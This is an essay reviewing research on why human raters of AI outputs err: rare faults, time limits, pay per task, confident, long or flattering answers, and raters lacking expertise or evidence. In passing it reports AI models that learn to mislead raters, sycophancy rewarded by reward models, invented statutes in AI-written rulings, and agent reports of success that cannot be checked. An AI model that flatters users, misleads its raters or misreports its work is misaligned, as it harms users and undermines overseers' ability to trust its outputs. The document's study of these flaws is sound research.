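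Averaging creates a separate problem that the second correction can fix. Suppose nine people each give a cell a 36% chance of being a blast cell when only 20% of cells are. Their average is 36%, but all nine have seen some sign of a blast cell, so their combined evidence should justify a much higher probability. In one example dataset, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were blast cells. With illustrative values of 3 for α and 2.8 for β, the correction would raise an average of 36% to about 75% and lower an average of 10% to about 2%. The researchers did not report correcting only the averages, so correcting each person's estimates first may be unnecessary.

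They also trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. Models that learned from yes/no labels in the 20% condition missed 24% of blast cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition. But all the models were worse calibrated than the labels they learned from. The raters' bias largely carried over to the models, though these were image classifiers, not reward models.

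### From cells to text and code

Raters have to find a false claim in a long answer before they can judge it, whereas a blast cell sits near the middle of the picture and only has to be classified. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people also have a quitting threshold, the time they will search before answering "no". If raters quit sooner when faults are rare, some will stop before they reach the false claim, and recalibration can't recover evidence that no rater saw.

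Few studies have tested this directly on text, and their results are mixed. Jethani, in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, asked people to judge the relevance of documents in sets where 10%, 50% or 90% were relevant. Participants made the most mistakes at 90%, and the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant. The 90% condition is the closest to rating a good model's outputs, because few of the documents were irrelevant. However, the reported result covers all mistakes, so it doesn't show that participants were missing the irrelevant documents in particular.

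In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) had people sort legitimate emails from phishing attempts. When phishing was rare, participants became less sensitive to it, which the standard account of the prevalence effect does not predict. They may have stopped checking each email too early. But detection was near chance in all three experiments, so the result may not apply to raters who can recognise the faults they are looking for.

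Experiments on code review show that reviewers find more faults when they expect them. In *Less is More* (2022), 33 developers reviewed code without being told to look for security problems. One of them found the first of two vulnerabilities and seven found the second. In groups that were told to look for security problems, between 46% and 61% found each one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 46% of the reviewers who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned that the code contained one. Neither experiment varied how common faults were. The instructions also told reviewers what kind of fault to look for, which could help even if their threshold for calling something a fault stayed the same.

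No published experiment appears to have varied the share of faulty AI outputs and measured how many faults raters missed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw, but it measured their willingness to use the tool. The case for a prevalence effect in AI feedback therefore rests on the theory and on its strong support from studies of people searching images.

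The effect should be clearest when raters check single outputs for errors or safety problems. Comparisons require raters to pick one output, but their threshold for acting on a suspected fault can still affect which one they pick. A rater who prefers the writing in output A must decide whether a doubtful claim in it is reason enough to pick B. If such claims have nearly always turned out to be true, the rater will probably stay with A. If this one is false, the reward model will then learn from a choice in which the error did not count against A.

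## Time limits and pay per task

A rater who doubts a claim can often settle the question by looking it up. A strict time limit may rule that out. Pay per task allows it, but a rater who spends five minutes checking one item loses what they could have earned on other items in that time. Either arrangement usually applies to everyone on a project, so it can push many raters at once to skip such checks.

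### The speed–accuracy trade-off

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes how people trade accuracy for speed when they choose between two options. It treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. Suppose output A is better than output B. The tally starts at zero, rises when the rater notices something in A's favour and falls when the rater notices something in B's. It drifts upwards at an average rate v, with random fluctuations of size s because raters misread sentences and overlook things. The rater picks A if the tally reaches the boundary a first, and B if it reaches −a first.

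P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. With v and s both equal to 1, a rater with a boundary of 1 is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the boundary lowers accuracy to 73% and cuts the average time by about 70%, to 0.23 units. Doubling the boundary raises accuracy to 98%, but decisions take two and a half times as long on average.

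Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply the model to raters comparing AI outputs. They note that the model's formula for choices matches the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, with 2va/s² in place of the score gap. In the example above, halving the boundary would therefore halve the gap that a reward model learns, from 2 to 1, but would not reverse it, so haste acts like random error in this simple version of the model.

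The model also shows why response times are a poor measure of care. Suppose a rater keeps the boundary at 1 for every comparison. On an easy pair, with a drift of 2, the rater takes 0.48 units of time and is right 98% of the time. On a hard pair, with a drift of 0.5, the rater takes 0.92 units and is right only 73% of the time. The faster judgments are more accurate, even though less time on either pair would make the rater less accurate.

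Studies that only record how long people took are therefore hard to interpret, and their results conflict. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster. The three students whom Abdulmumin and colleagues followed sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their agreement fell most sharply after their speed levelled off. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found no correlation between time and accuracy in one analysis and a positive association in another.

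### Why pay per task rewards satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term satisficing for settling on what is good enough, as some Mechanical Turk workers did with their stock phrases. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later argued that people satisfice more on questionnaires when the questions are hard and when they are less able or motivated to answer them. Comparing two long AI outputs is hard too. A rater can satisfice by lowering the boundary and choosing at the first sign that one output is better, or by gathering less evidence, for instance by reading only the opening paragraphs.

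Pay per task rewards both hasty decisions and skimming. In the example above, a rater who halves the boundary decides 3.3 times as fast, and would earn 3.3 times as much if reading took no time. Lowering the boundary doesn't shorten reading, so the actual gain is smaller. If reading a pair takes as long as a careful decision about it, the hasty rater earns about 53% more than the careful one. Skimming the outputs as well would increase the gain.

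Buying more rushed judgments may not make up for the accuracy lost to haste. The decision time for one judgment at 88% accuracy is enough for three at 73%, but a majority vote of those three is right only 82% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the raters make independent mistakes and need no time to read.

Flat payments also treat raters unequally. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, warns that flat rates can leave slow or careful workers with very low hourly earnings. The problem is worse when items vary widely in difficulty. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes for each comparison, and the developers estimated the cost per comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. A flat payment of 40 cents, the middle of that range, would come to $144 an hour for ten-second comparisons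 and $4.80 an hour for five-minute ones. Raters would then have good reason to avoid the hard items, or to rush them if they couldn't choose.

Raters can work faster and still judge carefully. One who moves between pages more quickly, for example, may still read them properly. Han, Maddalena and colleagues, in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, studied the clicks and keystrokes of crowd workers and found that they often used shortcuts that speed up the work and raise efficient workers' hourly earnings.

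*Counting on Consensus* recommends hourly rates that reflect how long the work takes, with higher pay for more complex items. Some companies instead add bonuses for accuracy, which require answers to check against. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, as with the Bing judges, but it also makes slow work expensive for the employer, who then has a reason to set a time limit.

### Timers for Google's contract raters

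In 2025, contract raters working on Google's AI products told the Guardian and WIRED that their time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15, and to less on some projects. Futurism, summarising the Guardian's report, adds that many raters also faced rapidly changing guidelines. Many of these raters worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic declined to comment when The Nation (2025) reported on its raters' campaign for better pay and job security.

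Some of the raters were in dispute with their employers. Goreja (2025), relaying WIRED's report, writes that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs and that many workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions. The dispute is a reason for caution about the raters' general description of the job, but less so about the timer length they reported, which colleagues could easily contradict.

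The effect of a 15-minute limit depends on how long the reading takes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators took a median of 5.2 minutes to read a pair of 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities. At that pace, two 500-word answers would take 5.8 minutes. Students in *EstLLM* (2026), a project on Estonian language models, needed about 6 minutes per pair to compare outputs for fluency, grammar and how well they followed instructions, and neither group had to check facts.

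If reading and rating two answers takes 6 minutes, a 30-minute limit leaves 24 minutes for fact-checking and a 15-minute limit leaves 9. Halving the limit cuts the time for checking by more than 60%, and a 5-minute limit would leave none. If the two answers together contain 20 claims worth checking, the average time per claim drops from 72 seconds to 27 when the limit is halved. Twenty-seven seconds is enough to run a search and glance at the first result, but rarely enough to compare sources.

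When its chatbot was still called Bard, Google told raters to judge some answers from what they knew or a quick web search. The guidelines, quoted in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, added: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater without medical training could not safely do that from memory.

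### Studies in which short limits did little harm

The main evidence for short time limits comes from research on search engines, in which people judge how relevant a document is to a query. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported "unexpected benefits" from limiting the time to judge. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail. Crowd workers in the United States and India judged news articles on a four-level scale, and the researchers compared their combined labels with labels trained assessors had given earlier.

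With no time limit, the US workers took a median of 13 seconds per article, and their agreement with the assessors (kappa) was 0.50. Limits of 15 or 30 seconds that let workers finish early made little difference, with agreement at 0.49 and 0.47. Agreement rose to 0.61 only when each article stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds.

In that last experiment, workers could not answer before the 30 seconds had passed, so the limit was also a minimum. More than three-quarters of the US workers' judgments in the untimed experiment had taken less than 30 seconds. The fixed time therefore slowed most judgments down, and the improvement may have come from preventing workers from rushing.

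The same experiment compared many quick judgments with a few slow ones by dividing 150 seconds of working time per article among different numbers of workers. Among US workers, agreement was 0.54 with 25 workers at 6 seconds each, 0.61 with five at 30 seconds and 0.48 with three at 50 seconds. Maddalena concludes that 25 to 30 seconds is best, but agreement was 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Quality was lowest on two technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, and Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better.

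Time limits had little effect on overall accuracy in a University of Waterloo study, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018). The 48 participants, nearly all of them students, each judged the relevance of 120 news articles or excerpts, half of which were relevant.

| Time limit | Average time taken | Correct judgments | Irrelevant items called relevant |
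|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9 seconds | 70% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17 seconds | 72% | 23% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the differences in the last column were. With less time, participants wrongly accepted more irrelevant items. They also accepted slightly more relevant ones, though not significantly, which helps explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. If raters checking AI outputs shifted in a similar way, they would approve more faulty outputs, and a developer who tracked only the share of correct judgments could miss the change.

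Participants also rarely reached the limits, running over the 15-second limit on 18% of items and the 60-second limit on 2%. The results therefore provide little evidence about limits that interrupt people's work, such as a 5-minute limit on checking two long answers.

### Evidence that takes time to find

Short time limits suit news articles because a reader can often recognise the subject within seconds. The drift-diffusion model describes such judgments well because it assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate. Evidence about AI outputs often doesn't. A rater notices length, layout and tone almost at once, but may need several minutes to discover that a stated dose is wrong. If the first impression favours the faulty output, raters who stop early will tend to make the same mistake.

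The time people have to answer can shift a whole group's judgments. In an experiment on legal-style reasoning, reported in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), Flanagan and colleagues asked people whether someone had broken a rule. Participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. Neither approach is simply a mistake, so the timing changed which standard people applied as well as how well they applied it. If a timer had the same effect on raters, their choices would reflect preferences they might not hold with more time to think.

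Raters in a hurry may also find it easier to approve an answer than to find fault with it. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters of AI answers about climate spent less time on high scores than on low ones. They also spent more time rating qualities such as accuracy and completeness than style and tone. Good answers may be easier to judge, so the timings don't prove that haste causes leniency. But if finding fault with an answer takes longer, pay per task gives raters a financial reason to approve it.

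A tight time limit is least risky for judgments of tone, topic or obvious failures to follow instructions. It is most risky for factual claims, mathematics and code, where a rater may have to finish a check before learning anything useful. Long outputs are also a problem, because just reading them can use up the time.

Setting one limit for a mixed batch is difficult even when nobody has to check facts. In the study of 450-word stories, annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and a 5-minute limit would have cut short at least half of all judgments. Leaving out the ratings of one of the faster annotators, a professional reader, changed the overall result about as much as leaving out those of much slower colleagues. A single limit therefore mostly affects harder comparisons and slower readers, who are not necessarily worse judges.

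Tight deadlines can also hide the harm they do. *Counting on Consensus* warns that they encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers usually can't check for rushed choices afterward.

### Experiments on time and AI outputs

Researchers who ask people to judge AI outputs often set a time limit but rarely vary it. Raters in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) had 45 seconds to judge each mathematical solution and were told to guess if time ran out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) allowed 3 minutes for an answer to a question and 10 for a program. Since everyone doing the same task had the same limit, these experiments can't show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented. *Not Too Short, Not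 Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI answers, but longer answers also took longer to read. The paper proposes time limits as one way for future experiments to separate the effect of length from the effect of reading time.

Two 2026 experiments did vary the time allowed, though for tasks other than comparing outputs. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, experts replaced their own correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI overall.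 The number of errors alone would not have shown this harm, much as overall accuracy did not show the harm at Waterloo.

The other experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), was much larger. Its 393 participants had 10 or 30 minutes to study a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. Some could use an AI chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. Those who began on their own wrote much better essays and remembered the documents better with 30 minutes than with 10, but those who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra time.

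More time may therefore do little to help raters who rely on AI from the start. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

Asking raters whether they had enough time may not reveal the problem either. Zhi and colleagues had participants assess their own critical thinking after the task, and these self-assessments hardly differed between conditions, even where essay quality did.

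## Confident, long and flattering answers

A rater who has no time to check an answer can still see how long it is, how neatly it is laid out and how confident it sounds. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this with the lens model from psychology, in which people infer qualities they cannot observe directly, such as accuracy, from cues they can. This is reasonable when judging people, since someone who explains a subject fluently and in detail often knows it. It is less safe with a language model, which can write fluent detail whether or not the claims are true.

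A general impression of an answer can also affect judgments of its specific qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They showed crowdworkers some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off-topic, but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers rightly marked them as less relevant, but also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although they had been instructed to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

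A separate group scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these scores most, and factual errors much less. The group may not have minded the errors, or it may not have noticed them. Raters agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction added to the input. One version of the instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious, defensive and uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, a second scored their quality, and a third rated how assertive they were.

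The instructions could have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves and treated their own judgments as the expert standard. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
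| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors at 11 times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive answers, but at less than twice their rate in cautious ones.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, however. Asking for caution raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead, while its assertive answer gave a recipe. A cleaner test of tone would keep every claim fixed and change only the wording around it.

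Still, the changes in content don't easily explain the result. If the assertive answers had been better, the researchers should have found fewer errors in them too. Their sample was small, with at most about 60 answers per tone, so the three rates amount to roughly 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, and the difference between 12 and 14 means little. Assertive answers were not clearly more accurate than ordinary ones, yet crowdworkers flagged errors in about half as many of them.

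It is also unclear from the rates how hedged wording affects raters. It might help them find real errors, or it might only make them more willing to report one, which would also add false alarms. Some crowdworkers may have marked an answer as wrong because the model sounded unsure of it. The researchers were not neutral judges either, because they knew what they were testing and could see each answer's tone.

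Crowdworkers also missed errors that they could have spotted without looking anything up. They found repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Haste may have contributed. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

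Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may be justified in good answers, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that an assertive tone misled anyone.

### Length and formatting

Much of the evidence on length comes from public comparison sites, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. On another site, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

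These figures can't separate a taste for length from a taste for better models that happen to write more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to separate them on the site Chatbot Arena, by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here r_A and r_B are the overall strengths of the two models, not scores for single answers. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the weight of that feature. A logistic regression finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes.

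The method works because a model's style varies from answer to answer. The more a model's win rate depends on having the longer answer, the more the regression attributes its wins to length rather than to the model. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and that A's answers usually contain one standard deviation more bold text than B's. If the weight for bold is 0.17, the adjusted gap is 0.24, and A's expected win rate falls to 56% when both answers have equal amounts of bold.

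*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each standard deviation increase in a feature.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
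| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%, so each effect is small for a single vote. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, and the regression splits the effect among length and these features. Varied vocabulary had the largest positive weight in the full model, 16.8%, and almost no relation to length. This variety may be stylistic, but it could also reflect the specific terms that a good answer needs.

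Estimates for single features also differ between sites and over time. On Chatbot Arena in 2024, LMSYS found that length had a weight of 0.249 and no formatting feature had more than 0.031. Huang and colleagues used the same scale for two rounds of voting in October 2026. In the first, lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had more weight than length (0.169). In the second, length had the most weight (0.394) and bold text had no detectable effect. The rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, so the margins of error were wide. The combined influence of presentation is better established than the share of any one feature.

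Small effects on single votes can add up to large changes in a ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell by 48. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the match on all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The regression can separate the effect of style from other influences on votes, but it can't show whether voters were right to favor that style.

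### When length is a merit

Extra length helps when it adds something the user needs, and short answers are more likely to leave such things out. The Compar:IA votes fit this pattern. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

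*RSI Arena* describes a more extreme case. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model, then trained it further using visitors' votes. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. After adjustment for length and formatting, a reference model would have won about 77% of votes against it before the change and about 55% afterwards. Some of the gain probably came from lengthening answers that had been too short to be useful, but the extra training may also have improved the model in other ways.

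Chen and colleagues analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest link to ratings of any feature they measured. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The median answer had 57 words, so many people may have had good reason to want longer ones.

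Participants also rated longer answers higher on being "factual and informative". Because the question combined two qualities, these ratings don't show that length made claims seem more accurate. Longer answers are usually more informative, and participants could have rated them higher for that reason alone.

Some of the effect of length is a preference rather than a mistake. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The researchers' software detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and requests for longer answers from 24%. It missed most requests of both kinds, so the true shares are probably higher.

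In other results, people seem more likely to have relied on a cue. Scale AI found that people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after a regression adjusted for length and formatting. Users may take the wait as a sign of careful work, though it adds nothing to the text. Slower models might also be better in ways that the regression didn't capture. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of what a model can do. Users chose whether to continue, though, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways.

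Only an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed can show how much of the effect is error. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that comparison sites run one. Such an experiment would work better for formatting than for length, because a developer can remove bold text without losing information but can rarely halve an answer without cutting content.

### Flattery

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Chatbot Arena answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones about 64% of the time. But tone had little weight once the regression included length and formatting, with a coefficient of 0.03 for a very positive tone and 0.24 for length. Flattery depends more on what an answer claims than on its tone. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them or take their side more than the facts justify.

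Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for causes of sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 label pairs of answers for 24 features, such as whether an answer agreed with the user, and used a regression to predict from these labels which answer people had preferred. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

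The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sharma and colleagues used separate features for explicit and implicit agreement, but the two estimates were negatively correlated, so the regression could raise one, lower the other and fit the data almost as well. They warn that the individual effect sizes may therefore be unreliable. The study also has the same weakness as the voting data, because answers that agree with the user may differ from others in ways the 24 features missed.

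Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to one kind of answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model that either supported them or did not.

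In all three experiments, participants rated replies that took their side about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of those replies more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to return to it. Some described the models that sided with them as "objective" or "fair". After the live chats, participants whose model had supported them felt 25% more in the right about the conflict than those whose model had not, and were 10% less willing to make amends.

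The first two experiments also tested whether presentation could explain the preference. One varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but they preferred support to criticism either way. A warmer tone did not significantly change the quality scores. Changing how a model sounds would therefore probably not remove the incentive to take the user's side.

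Every reply either endorsed or criticised the participants' behaviour, so the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody independent judged who was at fault, and some participants may have deserved the support they got. The first two experiments are better evidence of error, to the extent that one accepts the forum's judgment.

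The result may not apply to comparisons, because each participant scored only one kind of reply and never chose between a supportive answer and a critical one. Seeing both might expose the flattery, or it might make the criticism feel worse. Participants also judged replies about themselves, or about a person they imagined being, much as a user does when clicking thumbs-up. A contract worker who rates replies to a stranger has less reason to be pleased, so flattery may distort users' feedback more than that of hired raters.

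### Why raters make the same errors

Fatigue and distraction affect raters at different times, but everyone who compares the same two answers sees the same headings and confident tone, so a majority vote may help little. Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of about four judgments per answer, and crowdworkers still reported errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers. As with the blast cells, a majority could miss many errors even if raters judged independently, but tone also pushes them all in the same direction.

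Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much participants valued length. But adding personal information about participants improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11. The gain from personal information was small partly because the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure individual taste well. Even so, most of what could be predicted was common to the group. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, none of the measured traits, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the preference for supportive replies. Recruiting more varied raters may therefore not remove the bias.

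People also share a preference for flattery, but it is less obvious because it leads them to favour different claims. If one user supports a new tax and another opposes it, each may prefer the answer that agrees with them, so both choices reward agreement. A reward model takes the user's message as input along with the answer, so it can learn to score agreement highly on any subject, and models trained on its scores can learn to agree with users to score well. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

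## Raters who cannot check the answer

Even a rater who ignores length, layout and flattery may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Checking takes knowledge of the subject, evidence about the case, and an agreed standard for a good answer. When one of these is missing, the rater has to judge something other than correctness.

| What the rater lacks | Example | What the rater judges instead |
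|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A rater without medical training reads an answer about drug interactions | Whether the answer sounds plausible |
| Evidence | A programmer reads an AI's report that its code works, but sees no test results | Whether such a report is usually true |
| An agreed standard | Two psychiatrists differ on how firmly a reply should direct a suicidal user to a hospital | Which reply suits the rater's own taste or training |

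A doctor can supply missing knowledge, and test results can supply missing evidence. Neither can settle a dispute about what a good answer is.

### Lay and expert judgments

Results on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions, suggest that a web search does little to make up for missing knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that searching would not easily reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field chose the right one of four answers 34% of the time, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the whole web. Guessing would give 25%. People with a PhD in the field, or studying for one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems that the experts identified in retrospect.

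The scores suggest how well raters might do, although answering a question is not the same as rating an answer. Someone who knows the answer to 12% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 34%. If that person had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, they would pick the right one 56% of the time. By the same reasoning, experts who score 65% would pick the right one 77% of the time. Real outputs usually include an explanation, which could help a non-expert or mislead one.

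In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. Lay participants, who did not know the source, then judged whether answers were valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If the AI answers had been split evenly between high and low accuracy, participants would have judged only 54% of them correctly.

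The physicians' grades were an imperfect standard, however. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if one physician accepted it and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The physicians may also have been biased against AI. Three of them knew which answers came from AI and rated those answers less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who did not know found no significant difference.

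In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The model's advice used more complex language, which participants may have mistaken for quality. The experiment measured willingness to act, so it doesn't show that participants preferred worse advice.

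Even expert raters can miss errors if they do not read closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote rulings for an exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The rulings at first looked legally sound to the expert jury, but some cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points.

A developer who tests an AI grader against lay raters may overestimate the grader. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with an AI grader 80% of the time on questions about diet and mental health, more often than subject experts did.

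### Google's rule on skipping

One obvious safeguard is to let raters skip questions they do not understand. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted this option for contractors rating its Gemini model, a change also described in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of their information or contained harmful content requiring special consent forms.

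The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, whose raters later complained about shrinking time limits. One of the contractors objected that the point of skipping was to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports Google spokesperson Shira McNamara's reply that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new wording should not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

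This defence is reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether a table displays properly, but weaker for overall scores. Raters who understand only the style may let it influence their view of the content, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers let irrelevance affect their fact-checking. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, distorted ratings can lead a developer to release the wrong version of a model. The notes could limit the damage if Google gave less weight to the ratings they came with, but the news reports don't say whether it did.

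*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes from visitors. They left 17 unjudged because they did not know the subject well enough, which a rule like Google's would not have allowed. They considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

### When the evidence is missing

Knowledge is of limited use to a rater who can't see how the AI reached its answer. This is a growing problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by browsing websites. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a listings site and returns a street address. The address looks equally convincing whether the agent sorted the right listings by price or searched in the wrong place.

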